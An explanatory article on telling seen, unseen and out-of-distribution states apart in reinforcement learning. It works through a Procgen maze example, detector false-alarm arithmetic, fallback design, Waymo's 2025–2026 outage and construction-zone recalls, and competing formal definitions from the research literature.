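# Telling seen, unseen and out-of-distribution states apart in reinforcement learning

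## What are the three kinds of state?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to favour actions that bring more numerical reward. Engineers usually train the agent in a simulator or another limited setting, then deploy it elsewhere. After deployment, it meets some situations that occurred in training, others that are new but of the same sort, and occasionally one unlike anything the training covered. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the problem of identifying the last kind while the agent runs. Researchers less often try to separate the first two kinds, but Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) suggested at the end of *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that doing so could bring "a huge benefit in safety-critical situations".

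### A mouse in a maze

The simple video game Maze can illustrate most of this subject. It is one of sixteen games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) released as Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In Maze, a mouse looks for a single piece of cheese. An algorithm generates the mazes, on grids from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25, so the supply is practically endless. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 of them.

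The *state* is the situation the agent is in, which here means the layout of the walls and the positions of the cheese and the mouse. The agent receives an *observation*, an image of 64 by 64 pixels. At each step the agent picks an *action* (up, down, left or right), and the game returns a new state and a *reward*, which is 10 for reaching the cheese and otherwise 0. An *episode* begins with the mouse on its starting square and ends when it reaches the cheese or runs out of time. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns each observation into a choice of action. Training changes only the policy.

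Since the reward arrives only at the end, the training algorithm needs some way to judge the moves that came before it. It uses the *value* of a state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy, with later rewards counting a little less:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_{t+k}$ the reward $k$ steps later and $\gamma$ the discount. With the discount of 0.999 that Cobbe and colleagues used, a square has a value of about 9.8 if the mouse will reach the cheese from it in 20 moves, about 8.2 if it will take 200 moves, and 0 if the mouse will wander until time runs out. A network learns to predict these values, and its output, the *value estimate*, can be badly wrong. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used for most of the maze results below, makes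 an action more likely if it turned out better than the value estimate predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse.

Each maze is a *level*. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats the level as a hidden or visible "context", which the game draws at the start of an episode and keeps fixed until the episode ends. A full state therefore consists of the level and whatever varies inside it. A mouse in the bottom left corner of maze 12 is in a different state from a mouse in the bottom left corner of maze 13.

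### Seen, unseen and out of distribution

A *seen state* is one that occurred in the training data, such as a square of maze 12 where the mouse stood during training. Not every square of maze 12 is a seen state, because a mouse that soon learns a short way to the cheese leaves whole corridors unvisited. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines this case in a similar game by keeping the layout and goal of each training level and changing only the agent's starting position and direction.

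Maze 1,001 comes from the same generator as the training mazes but was not one of them. Its squares are *unseen in-distribution states* because they did not occur in training but could have.

An *out-of-distribution state* is one that the training source would not produce, or would produce with negligible probability. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made such states by changing the physics of simulated tasks and by corrupting the images that the agent receives. The equivalents for the mouse are a maze whose walls move and a camera that fills the picture with noise. The noise is obvious in a single frame, but a maze with moving walls may look ordinary in any one frame. The difference shows up in a *transition* (a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows), because no wall moved during an episode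 in training.

OOD states can also look ordinary. Sedlmeier and colleagues trained an agent on a 12 by 4 grid, always starting it on the left with the goal on the right. They then moved the start and goal zones one column at a time until the two had swapped places. The walls and rules stayed the same, but each shift took the states further from the training data, so being out of distribution is partly a matter of degree.

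*Problem Space Transformations for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Behavioural Cloning* (2024), which deals with policies that learn by copying demonstrations, defines the three kinds of state formally. Let $D$ be the training data, $\Omega(x)$ the probability density that the source of the data assigns to state $x$, and $\epsilon$ a small threshold. A seen state is in $D$. An unseen in-distribution state is outside $D$ but has $\Omega(x) \geq \epsilon$. An OOD state has $\Omega(x) < \epsilon$. Researchers have to choose $\Omega$ and $\epsilon$, and they define "in distribution" in conflicting ways. Sedlmeier and colleagues, for example, count everything absent from the training data as OOD, which would make every state in maze 1,001 OOD.

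### Two questions in one list

The usual list has three kinds of state: states from training, new states that the policy generalises to, and OOD states. The first and last are defined by where a state comes from, while the second also depends on how well the policy acts. The list therefore leaves out a new maze from the familiar generator in which the mouse gets lost, and an OOD maze that it solves. Treating origin and outcome separately gives six cases, since the policy can succeed or fail in states from each of the three origins.

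| Origin of the state | The policy acts well | The policy acts badly |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | In maze 12 the mouse takes the short way to the cheese, as it did in training | In maze 640 the mouse circles near the start, as it did throughout training |
| Unseen, in distribution | In maze 1,001 the mouse finds the cheese at the first attempt | In maze 1,002 the mouse goes back and forth in a dead end until time runs out |
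| Out of distribution | In a maze larger than the generator ever makes, the mouse still finds the cheese | With noise over the camera image, the mouse pushes against a wall |

The unseen states in the left-hand column, from either source, are the *generalised-to* states. Judging whether an agent acts well requires a standard. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) requires a state's value under the agent's policy to be close to its value under the best possible policy, and the agent's value estimate to be close to the true value. It applies both tests to three sets of states: those the agent reaches by following its policy, those it could reach only by acting differently, and those it could never reach from its starting points. These sets don't exactly match the rows above, but they also group states by origin so that performance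 can be measured in each group. Most maze experiments use a cruder test and check only whether the mouse got the cheese.

All six cases occur in practice. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained agents with PPO on 200 Procgen mazes. The agents averaged 9.45 out of 10 on those mazes and 5.78 on new ones. Since an episode earns either 10 or 0, they failed in roughly one episode in eighteen on mazes they had trained on. Cobbe and colleagues picked one hard maze and trained on it alone for 200 million steps, but the average return was still 0. An agent that moves at random in that maze almost never reaches the goal, so the algorithm had no reward to learn from.

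An agent may succeed in seen states through memorization alone. Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the cheese from the image, gave the policy a memory and trained it on 128 mazes. It succeeded in 85% of episodes on the training mazes but did only about as well as random movement on new ones. Their explanation is that an agent can bump into walls until it can tell from the pattern which training maze it is in, and then follow the route it memorized.

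An agent's success in unseen in-distribution states depends heavily on how much it trained on. Bagatella, Rolínek and colleagues (2021), in *Planning from Pixels in Environments with Combinatorially Hard Search Spaces*, tested PPO on 100 new mazes of the game's easier setting. It solved 16.8% of them after training on 10 mazes, 66.7% after 1,000, and 88% after 10,000. These figures are old, and PPO was not the best method even then. Bagatella and colleagues' own planner, which searches a learned model of the maze, reached 89.7% with 1,000 training mazes. The test mazes came from the same source throughout, so knowing that a maze is new and comes from the right generator is not enough to predict whether an agent like the one in the example will solve it.

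A policy can succeed more often out of distribution than in it, as a study of robot navigation shows. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, trained policies for a simulated wheeled robot on maps from four different generators and tested each policy on 1,000 maps per generator. The policy trained on mazes reached its goal in 75.1% of new mazes, but in 84.6% of open maps with scattered obstacles, which came from a generator not used in its training. This is probably because open maps are easier, since policies trained on the other two generators succeeded on 93.6% and 98.7% of them. The policy trained on open maps succeeded in only 3.3% of mazes and crashed in the rest.

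An alarm that went off on every unfamiliar map would therefore have correctly flagged the maps as new in both cases, but it would have stopped the maze-trained robot mostly on runs that were going to succeed. Success also depends on how far the new states are from the training states. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), agents trained with the best method on 15 by 15 grids solved over half of the 51 by 51 mazes but no more than 8% of the 101 by 101 mazes, although both sizes were outside the training range.

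### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A *detector* is a procedure that gives each state or transition a numerical score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), engineers fit the detector to recordings of normal operation, and it then produces one score per time step. A higher score is stronger evidence that something is abnormal. For the mouse, a crude score might be the difference between the current image and the most similar image from training.

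Two rates describe how well the alarm works. The *detection rate* is the share of target cases that set it off, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of all other cases that do. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either. Sedlmeier and colleagues set their threshold at the average score on the training data plus one standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of ordinary training cases would exceed this threshold. For one of their detectors, Mittag and colleagues instead use the highest score in a held-out set of normal transitions, which keeps false alarms rare but misses more real changes. If every step is scored, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces between two and three false alarms on average in a 256-step episode.

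Researchers use the *AUROC* to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen target case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sedlmeier et al. (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, use it to compare detectors across repeated training runs. Even when a detector has a high AUROC, someone still has to find a good threshold before deploying it.

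Every one of these measures depends on what the target is. Take seven invented states with their scores:

| Score | Out of distribution? | Does the policy fail? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | yes |
| 0.7 | no | yes |
| 0.6 | yes | no |
| 0.4 | yes | no |
| 0.3 | no | no |
| 0.2 | no | no |
| 0.1 | no | yes |

If OOD states are the target, the three targets and four other states form twelve pairs. The target has the higher score in ten of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. If failures are the target, the same detector gives the target the higher score in eight of twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.35, the alarm catches all three OOD states and goes off in one of the four others. The same alarm catches two of the three failures and goes off in half of the states where the policy was doing fine.

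Mittag and colleagues point out that a reinforcement learning policy helps to generate its own future inputs, because each action changes what comes next. Image classifiers mostly don't have this complication. One wrong turn can lead the mouse through a long run of unfamiliar squares, and the scores along the way are far from independent. Because timing also matters, Mittag and colleagues measure the delay between the start of a disturbance and the alarm.

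### Two kinds of uncertainty

Many detectors base their score on an estimate of uncertainty, so it matters which kind of uncertainty they estimate. Sedlmeier and colleagues explain the difference with cars on a motorway. If an observer tries to predict how far cars travel in a given time without recording their speed, the distances will vary in a way that data on more cars can't explain. This uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from randomness in the world, relative to what the observer measures. If the observer does record speed, but every car so far has driven at the same speed, the uncertainty about a faster car is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and more data would reduce it.

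A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks on different samples of the data and measure how far their predictions spread. The networks should agree where data are plentiful, but may disagree where data are thin. Sedlmeier and colleagues build on an older result for regression models, including neural networks, that epistemic uncertainty at a point is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data there. This makes it a natural clue to where a state came from, but a weaker clue to how the agent will do there. In Cobbe and colleagues' single hard maze, the agent had 200 million steps of data and never learned to find the cheese, so a value estimate of 0 would have been both confident and correct.

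Mixing up the two kinds causes a different error. Suppose one training maze has an icy corridor where the mouse slips in a random direction half the time. After a thousand visits, the next square is as unpredictable as it was at the start, so a detector that scores only unpredictability will keep raising alarms there even though the corridor is familiar.

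## Why does the difference matter when an agent is deployed?

If a detector flags an unseen state the policy can handle as out-of-distribution, it interrupts a policy that was working. If it misses a state that really is out-of-distribution, the policy carries on and may fail without warning, because a policy network produces an action for any input. Even when noise covers the camera image, the mouse's network still chooses up, down, left or right. *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022), an article from the German applied research institute Fraunhofer, gives the example of a car that meets an unknown obstacle and keeps producing control commands as if the road were familiar.

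### What happens after an alarm

The *fallback* is what the system does after an alarm. The simplest one is to stop, which suits a robot arm behind a fence but not an aircraft in flight or a car in a fast lane. The system can also hand over to a human, if someone is free and has time to understand the situation. Or it can switch to a simpler controller, which might only hold the lane and reduce speed, but which engineers can check more thoroughly than the policy. Some agents learn when to ask for help, so engineers don't have to set the rule in advance.

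Detecting a hazard helps little if the agent then responds wrongly. In May 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed a recall over floods. On faster roads, its cars might detect a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator.

Stopping can also do harm. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request a confirmation check before choosing what to do. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*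 (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars freezing mid-ride and videos of several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

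Waymo says its cars already had a workable rule for dark signals. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, many more cars requested checks at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another 15 minutes. An average false-alarm rate from ordinary days doesn't predict this backlog, because the requests on those days don't all come together. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively.

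Waymo doesn't mention reinforcement learning in this account or in its later recall report on construction zones, and it is unclear how much the company relies on it. Its cases are evidence about alarms and fallbacks in deployed machines, whatever method produced the driving policy.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector with good test results can still raise mostly false alarms, because OOD states are usually rare. For example, in a hypothetical run of 100,000 states, the policy acts well in all but the 100 that are OOD.

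| Kind of state | Number | Share that raise an alarm | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of distribution | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Seen in training | 79,900 | 1% | 799 |
| Unseen, and the policy handles it | 20,000 | 21% | 4,200 |
| All | 100,000 | | 5,094 |

The detection rate is 95%. There are 4,999 false alarms among 99,900 ordinary states, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. Yet only 95 of the 5,094 alarms are real, which is under 2%. In general, if $p$ is the share of states that are OOD, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

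$$P(\text{OOD} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

A better detection rate hardly helps. Even if the detector caught all 100 OOD states, just under 2% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand. The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare OOD states are.

Of the false alarms, 84% occur on unseen states that the policy generalises to. Engineers who tested the detector only on seen states would have measured a false-alarm rate of 1% and expected about 1,000 false alarms, a fifth of the actual number. The overall rate also depends on how many of the states are unseen. If the agent moved to an environment where 50,000 of every 100,000 states were unseen, and the detector's false-alarm rate for each kind of state stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to 11%.

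Whether under 2% is good enough depends on the two costs. Suppose every alarm leads to a stop, all stops cost the same, and a stop always prevents the harm that an OOD state would otherwise cause. The detector is then worth having if that harm costs more than about 54 stops. This is easy to satisfy when the harm is a collision with a road worker and the stop is a short pause in a yard. It is much harder when the stop blocks a junction. A detector that could recognise generalised-to states and leave them alone would remove 4,200 false alarms, and about one alarm in nine would be real. (States come in runs, so one unfamiliar corridor might produce fifty alarms but only one stop. The arithmetic is the same if each row counts separate encounters.)

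### "Everything new is dangerous"

Judging what a policy can do is difficult. Engineers can avoid this by treating every situation the agent did not encounter in training as outside its capabilities, which Fraunhofer calls the "everything new is dangerous" assumption. They then need to determine which situations the agent knows, rather than which it can handle. For this they can use novelty detection, which researchers have long studied in other parts of machine learning.

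A participant in the online discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* proposed a blunt rule under which an agent carries out a controlled shutdown whenever an input lies outside the training distribution. In the participant's example, a factory robot drops a part, follows it and opens an emergency exit. Because daylight, sky and buildings look nothing like the factory, an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress typical inputs and rebuild them, would rebuild this scene badly. The large error would trigger a lower-level controller to take over and stop the robot. The robot could also predict what its sensors will receive next and shut down if its prediction errors build up. Engineers would add the badly predicted cases to the training data, ideally with a human approving each update, so that a new situation need not stop the robot permanently.

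The best argument for making an agent stop in unfamiliar conditions is that it may keep its skills there but no longer pursue the goal its designers intended. A robot may move competently through a strange place and still do the wrong thing. The rule also has little downside if stopping causes little disruption and the workplace rarely changes.

In other settings, treating every unseen state as OOD is a serious drawback, because it prevents the agent from using what it has generalised. Fraunhofer itself calls the assumption "quite limiting" and gives the example of a robot that has learned to stack cubes. If someone replaces one cube with a bigger cube or a sphere, a strict visual detector rejects either object because it looks new, although only the sphere is too hard for the robot to stack. In the run of 100,000 states, a detector that applied the assumption perfectly would raise an alarm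 in all 20,000 unseen states as well as the 100 OOD ones. Only one alarm in 201 would be real, a smaller share than with the imperfect detector.

The rule can also miss danger. In reply to the shutdown proposal, another participant imagined a new machine with its own AI arriving on the factory floor. The robot may behave badly because it has never worked beside another AI system, but the machine looks ordinary enough for the autoencoder to compress it well, so no alarm goes off. Novelty alarms also match dangerous events poorly in tests.

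### Thirteen construction zones

In six incidents on 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo attributed the defect to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A better detector would address only the first cause, because a car with the wrong priorities can still drive between cones it has correctly identified.

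Waymo said in May that its cars safely navigated construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day" (SFist, 2026), presumably mostly on ordinary streets. The thirteen incidents therefore look more like bad actions in unseen in-distribution states than encounters with out-of-distribution states, although only Waymo could check this. Stopping at every construction zone would have prevented the incidents, but it would also have caused thousands of needless stops a day.

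Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of incidents. Its new software improved recognition, changed the priorities and made a car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Slowing down is a sensible fallback when the alarm is unreliable, since a false alarm usually delays the trip only slightly. The company began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, and passenger rides there returned gradually from late July, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

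Even after these changes, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over their handling of closed freeway lanes and their failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

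Waymo said that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Sataua noted that, by the company's figures, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June. An agent can have an excellent average and still fail repeatedly in one rare kind of state, because such states contribute little to the average.

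### What safety standards require

ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, for instance because a sensor or an algorithm can't handle the situation. Engineers who follow it classify each scenario by whether they know about it and whether it is hazardous, so unknown but harmless scenarios have their own category. They must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown hazardous ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This resembles the division between origin and outcome, except that "unknown" here means unknown to the engineers, who may know about a scenario that is absent from the policy's training data. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, extends this kind of safety work to training data, testing and measures during operation.

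A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It holds only within the system's *operational design domain*, the conditions for which its makers claim it is safe. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish this domain from what the data cover and from what the model has learned. Their example is a traffic sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. Another sign may appear in plenty of images, but the model may still fail to recognise it because of how its developers trained it.

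A detector that compares inputs with the training data might flag the Chinese sign and the rare European one, but would probably miss the sign that the model failed to learn. The two flagged signs also call for different responses. The makers promised only that the car could cope with European signs, so an alarm at a rare one is evidence that they need more data. For Chinese signs, it may be enough to keep the car out of China. Hodge and colleagues want developers to decide before deployment what the system will do immediately after an alert, and how they will assess the alert and correct the problem.

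### Sorting take-overs by cause

When a human driver takes over from an automated car, engineers have to work out afterwards whether the policy failed or the driver simply wanted to drive. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses out-of-distribution states to decide which take-overs should change a driving policy. The researchers trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator and drew their test cases from 2,843 take-overs during road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou.

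Their method uses a model trained on the agent's past drives to predict how other road users move. For each road user in a recording, the model generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If the real position has a probability below 0.01% under the resulting distribution, the state counts as OOD. The method then searches back from the take-over to find when each road user first did something this improbable. For example, a pedestrian might speed up when the model predicted they would give way. The method then trains the policy on simulated variations of the scene that include this behaviour. If nobody did anything improbable, the method classes the take-over as casual and discards it.

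Zhou and colleagues tested whether the method discards casual take-overs by treating 2,400 frames of normal driving as casual take-overs, which is easier than collecting real ones. The method classified 92.5% of the frames correctly, and its errors fell from 179 to 7 when it considered only road users within 20 metres. In 94.7% of 600 simulated stops for rubbish on the road, it also recognised that the cause was outside the policy.

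The retrained policy passed 82% of the test cases with people rushing across the road and 81% of those with cars cutting in. A policy trained on plain replays of the take-overs passed 55% and 58%. The improvement depended on identifying when the cause began. When the researchers chose that moment at random, the pass rates were 49% and 50%, and the car became so cautious that it got stuck in 39% of the crossing cases.

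The version without the 20-metre limit would be unusable as a live alarm. It misjudged 7.5% of normal frames, which at two frames a second means a false alarm about every seven seconds. It can work after the event because a driver has already picked out the few seconds worth examining. But the method assumes that a policy's failures begin with an OOD state. If the policy makes a mistake in ordinary traffic and the driver takes over, the method will detect no OOD state, class the take-over as casual and discard the data that could have corrected the mistake.

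## What does "in distribution" mean when the policy makes its own data?

An image classifier usually learns from a fixed collection of pictures, so its training distribution is the source of those pictures. A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, and what it collects depends on how it acts. Early in training the mouse wanders, and later it heads for the cheese, so the data keep changing even though the mazes and the rules stay the same.

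Suppose training has ten equal stages. In the first, the mouse spends 2% of its time on a certain corner square of maze 12, and in each later stage 0.01%. If $\rho^{\pi_k}(s)$ is the share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ while it follows policy $\pi_k$, the average over $K$ stages is

$$\bar\rho(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho^{\pi_k}(s)$$

This comes to about 0.21% for the corner. With a threshold of 0.1%, the corner is in distribution for training as a whole but out of distribution for the finished policy.

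It isn't obvious whether "in distribution" should refer to the states the finished policy visits or to all the states seen during training. PPO learns mainly from data that the current policy has just collected, which favours the first option. But earlier data may still matter. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl and colleagues (2020) found evidence that temporary changes in the training data can permanently affect a network's internal features and make it generalise worse.

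Narrower data can also change what the agent learns. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a T-shaped maze where a green or purple signal at the start shows which of two goals gives a reward. Once an agent always takes the same path for each colour, it can infer the colour from its location and forget the signal. When the researchers added ice that pushed agents from one path to the other, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal. The agents had seen every square, but a trained agent would not normally be on the path it takes for purple after a green signal.

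Suau and colleagues call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation, meaning generalisation to other routes through the same environment. They class it as a special case of OOD generalisation, as does *Breaking Habits* (2025), even though the other routes were possible in the original maze.

### What the agent could have reached

One way to deal with a changing policy is to consider which states the agent could have reached, whether or not it reached them in training. Witty and colleagues take this approach because they think the usual test on held-out data is misleading here. It measures how well the agent uses the data it collected, but ignores how it explored. For example, a mouse that never left three corridors could pass a test drawn from those corridors.

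Let $P_\pi(s)$ be the probability that an agent encounters state $s$ when it begins in one of its possible starting states and follows policy $\pi$. Let $\alpha$ be a small threshold and $S$ the set of all valid states. Then

$$S_{\text{on}} = \{s : P_\pi(s) > \alpha\}, \qquad S_{\text{reachable}} = \{s : P_{\pi'}(s) > \alpha \text{ for some policy } \pi'\}$$

$$S_{\text{off}} = S_{\text{reachable}} \setminus S_{\text{on}}, \qquad S_{\text{unreachable}} = S \setminus S_{\text{reachable}}$$

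Witty and colleagues call good performance in on-policy states *repetition*, in off-policy states *interpolation*, and in unreachable states *extrapolation*. For repetition, every on-policy state must satisfy

$$|\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$$

where $\hat v$ is the agent's value estimate, $v_\pi$ the true value under its policy, $v^*$ the value under the best policy, and $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small tolerances. For interpolation and extrapolation, the same conditions must hold for every action available in the state, including those the policy would not choose.

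An unreachable state can be quite ordinary. In one example, the agent moves one column to the right at every step, so it can never get to the corner directly above its starting square. If someone placed the agent there, it could still reach the goal.

An evaluator can apply this scheme with only the environment and the finished policy, which is useful when the developer keeps the training records private. But an off-policy state may have occurred many times early in training, so an agent that memorised a value for every reachable state would pass the interpolation test without generalising.

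*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar idea to levels. Its reachable set $S_r$ contains every state that some sequence of actions could reach, with any probability above zero, from the starting states of the training levels. An agent can't leave this set by acting, because whatever it can reach from a reachable state is itself reachable. If $S_0^{\text{test}}$ is the set of starting states in the test levels, there are two settings:

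$$\text{reachable generalisation: } S_0^{\text{test}} \subseteq S_r \qquad\quad \text{unreachable generalisation: } S_0^{\text{test}} \cap S_r = \emptyset$$

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) uses Four Rooms, a grid game in which doorways connect four rooms. A test level is reachable only if its doorways and goal are in the same places as in some training level, because the agent can walk to a different starting square but can't move the doorways or the goal.

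A policy that is optimal throughout $S_r$ will also be optimal in every reachable test level, even if it has memorised everything. This guarantee doesn't extend to unreachable levels. An agent may still be unlikely to visit a reachable state. In Cobbe and colleagues' single hard maze, the cheese was reachable, but the agent never learned to find it.

An unreachable level, such as maze 1,001, can still be in distribution. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) points out that training and test levels may come from the same source even if no action leads from one to the other. But it treats a move from simulation to the real world as OOD, because the source of the simulated levels doesn't produce real scenes.

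This relies on knowing what the source can produce. In one of their examples, four training levels each have a different background colour, and the test level has a white background. We can't tell from the four training levels alone whether white was among the colours the source could produce.

### What has changed in the world

Another group of definitions starts from the environment. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) adapts a distinction from supervised learning, where each training example has a label. In that setting, a sensory anomaly changes the inputs but not the labels, as when a cat is photographed in fog. A semantic anomaly involves a change in the labels, as when an animal belongs to none of the known classes.

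Reinforcement learning data have no such labels, so Nasvytis and colleagues define anomalies by the part of the environment they affect. A *sensory anomaly*, such as dirt on a camera lens, changes what the agent observes but not how the environment works. A *semantic anomaly*, such as altered gravity, changes the transition function $P(S' \mid S, A)$, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. They call detecting either kind generalised OOD detection.

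Neither category covers an agent that reaches an unfamiliar part of an unchanged environment. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) includes this case. In *state-based OOD execution*, the agent reaches a state where it is uncertain, usually because it has too little training experience there. In *environment-based OOD execution*, the agent acts in an environment whose transition function differs from the one in training.

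They look for one condition that covers both. Let $T_t$ be the transition function as the agent experienced it in training, $T_d$ the one in deployment, $\Pi(s_1)$ the action that the policy takes in state $s_1$, and $\delta$ a tolerance. They first consider comparing the two functions:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(T_t(s_2 \mid s_1, \Pi(s_1)) \neq T_d(s_2 \mid s_1, \Pi(s_1))\big) > \delta$$

This would miss places that were unpredictable in training and are just as unpredictable now. Prashant and colleagues want to flag those too, so they compare the state that actually follows, $s_2$, with the state that training would lead one to expect:

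$$\mathbb{P}\big(\mathbb{E}_{T_t(s \mid s_1, \Pi(s_1))}[s] \neq s_2\big) > \delta$$

When states are discrete, as in a grid, the most frequent next state can replace the expected one. In the icy corridor, the mouse slips in a random direction half the time. If each slip is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, the next square differs from the most frequent one in three steps out of eight. This rate exceeds a tolerance of 0.1, so the corridor counts as OOD however often the mouse has crossed it.

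### How similar is similar enough?

*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) begins with the strictest definition, under which everything that did not occur in training is unknown. This definition still requires choosing a unit, such as a single state, a transition or an entire episode. A mouse's episode could be new even if it visits only squares it knows and makes only moves it has made before, because the order never occurred in training. The strict definition makes safety guarantees easier, because the agent's behaviour is already known from training.

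To allow for generalisation, they then count a situation as known if it is similar enough to those in training, and they list seven bases for judging similarity.

| Basis | Two situations are similar when |
|---|---|
| Single states | the distance between them, $\lVert s - s' \rVert_p$, is small |
| Trajectories | the distances added up over all time steps are small |
| Process | a model of the training data gives the new states a high probability, or predicts the new transitions well |
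| Context | background settings, such as friction, match |
| Semantics | the meaning matches, for example because the same kinds of object are present |
| Reward or value | the agent can expect similar rewards from there on |
| Task | the agent has the same job to do |

These bases can disagree sharply. In a 25-by-25 maze, turning one open cell into a wall changes only 1/625 of the image, but may force the mouse to take a long detour. Repainting all the walls changes much of the image but doesn't affect the routes. The bases nearer the bottom of the table are closer to what engineers care about, but harder to measure. Haider and colleagues know of no universal measure of semantic similarity, and a deployed agent usually doesn't receive its reward signal.

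They also separate three reasons a state may be unknown to the agent. The environment may have changed since training, the agent may have explored too little, or it may have learned too little from what it did explore. Engineers could in principle find gaps in exploration or learning by testing in the training environment before deployment, but those tests can't reveal later changes to the environment. A gap in learning can make even a seen state unknown to the agent, for instance because the network has forgotten it.

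### Four cases under five definitions

To compare the definitions, we can replace the mouse with a small wheeled robot, so that friction matters. The robot has trained in 1,000 mazes, always on the same floor and with a clean camera. It then faces four situations: a corner of maze 12 that it visited a few times early in training and now avoids, a new maze (maze 1,001), a floor with twice the friction, and a smudge on its lens. None of the five works discusses all four, so some entries are inferences from the definitions.

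| Case | Witty and colleagues | Weltevrede and colleagues | Nasvytis and colleagues | Prashant and colleagues | Haider and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely visited corner | Off-policy (interpolation) | Reachable | No anomaly | State-based OOD | Known if this exact state occurred; otherwise unknown for lack of exploration |
| Held-out maze | Unreachable (extrapolation) | Unreachable but in distribution | No anomaly, if the layout is part of the state | State-based OOD | Unknown by exact match, similar by task |
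| Doubled friction | Outside the scheme (transfer learning) | Unreachable and OOD | Semantic anomaly | Environment-based OOD | Unknown because the environment changed, similar by task |
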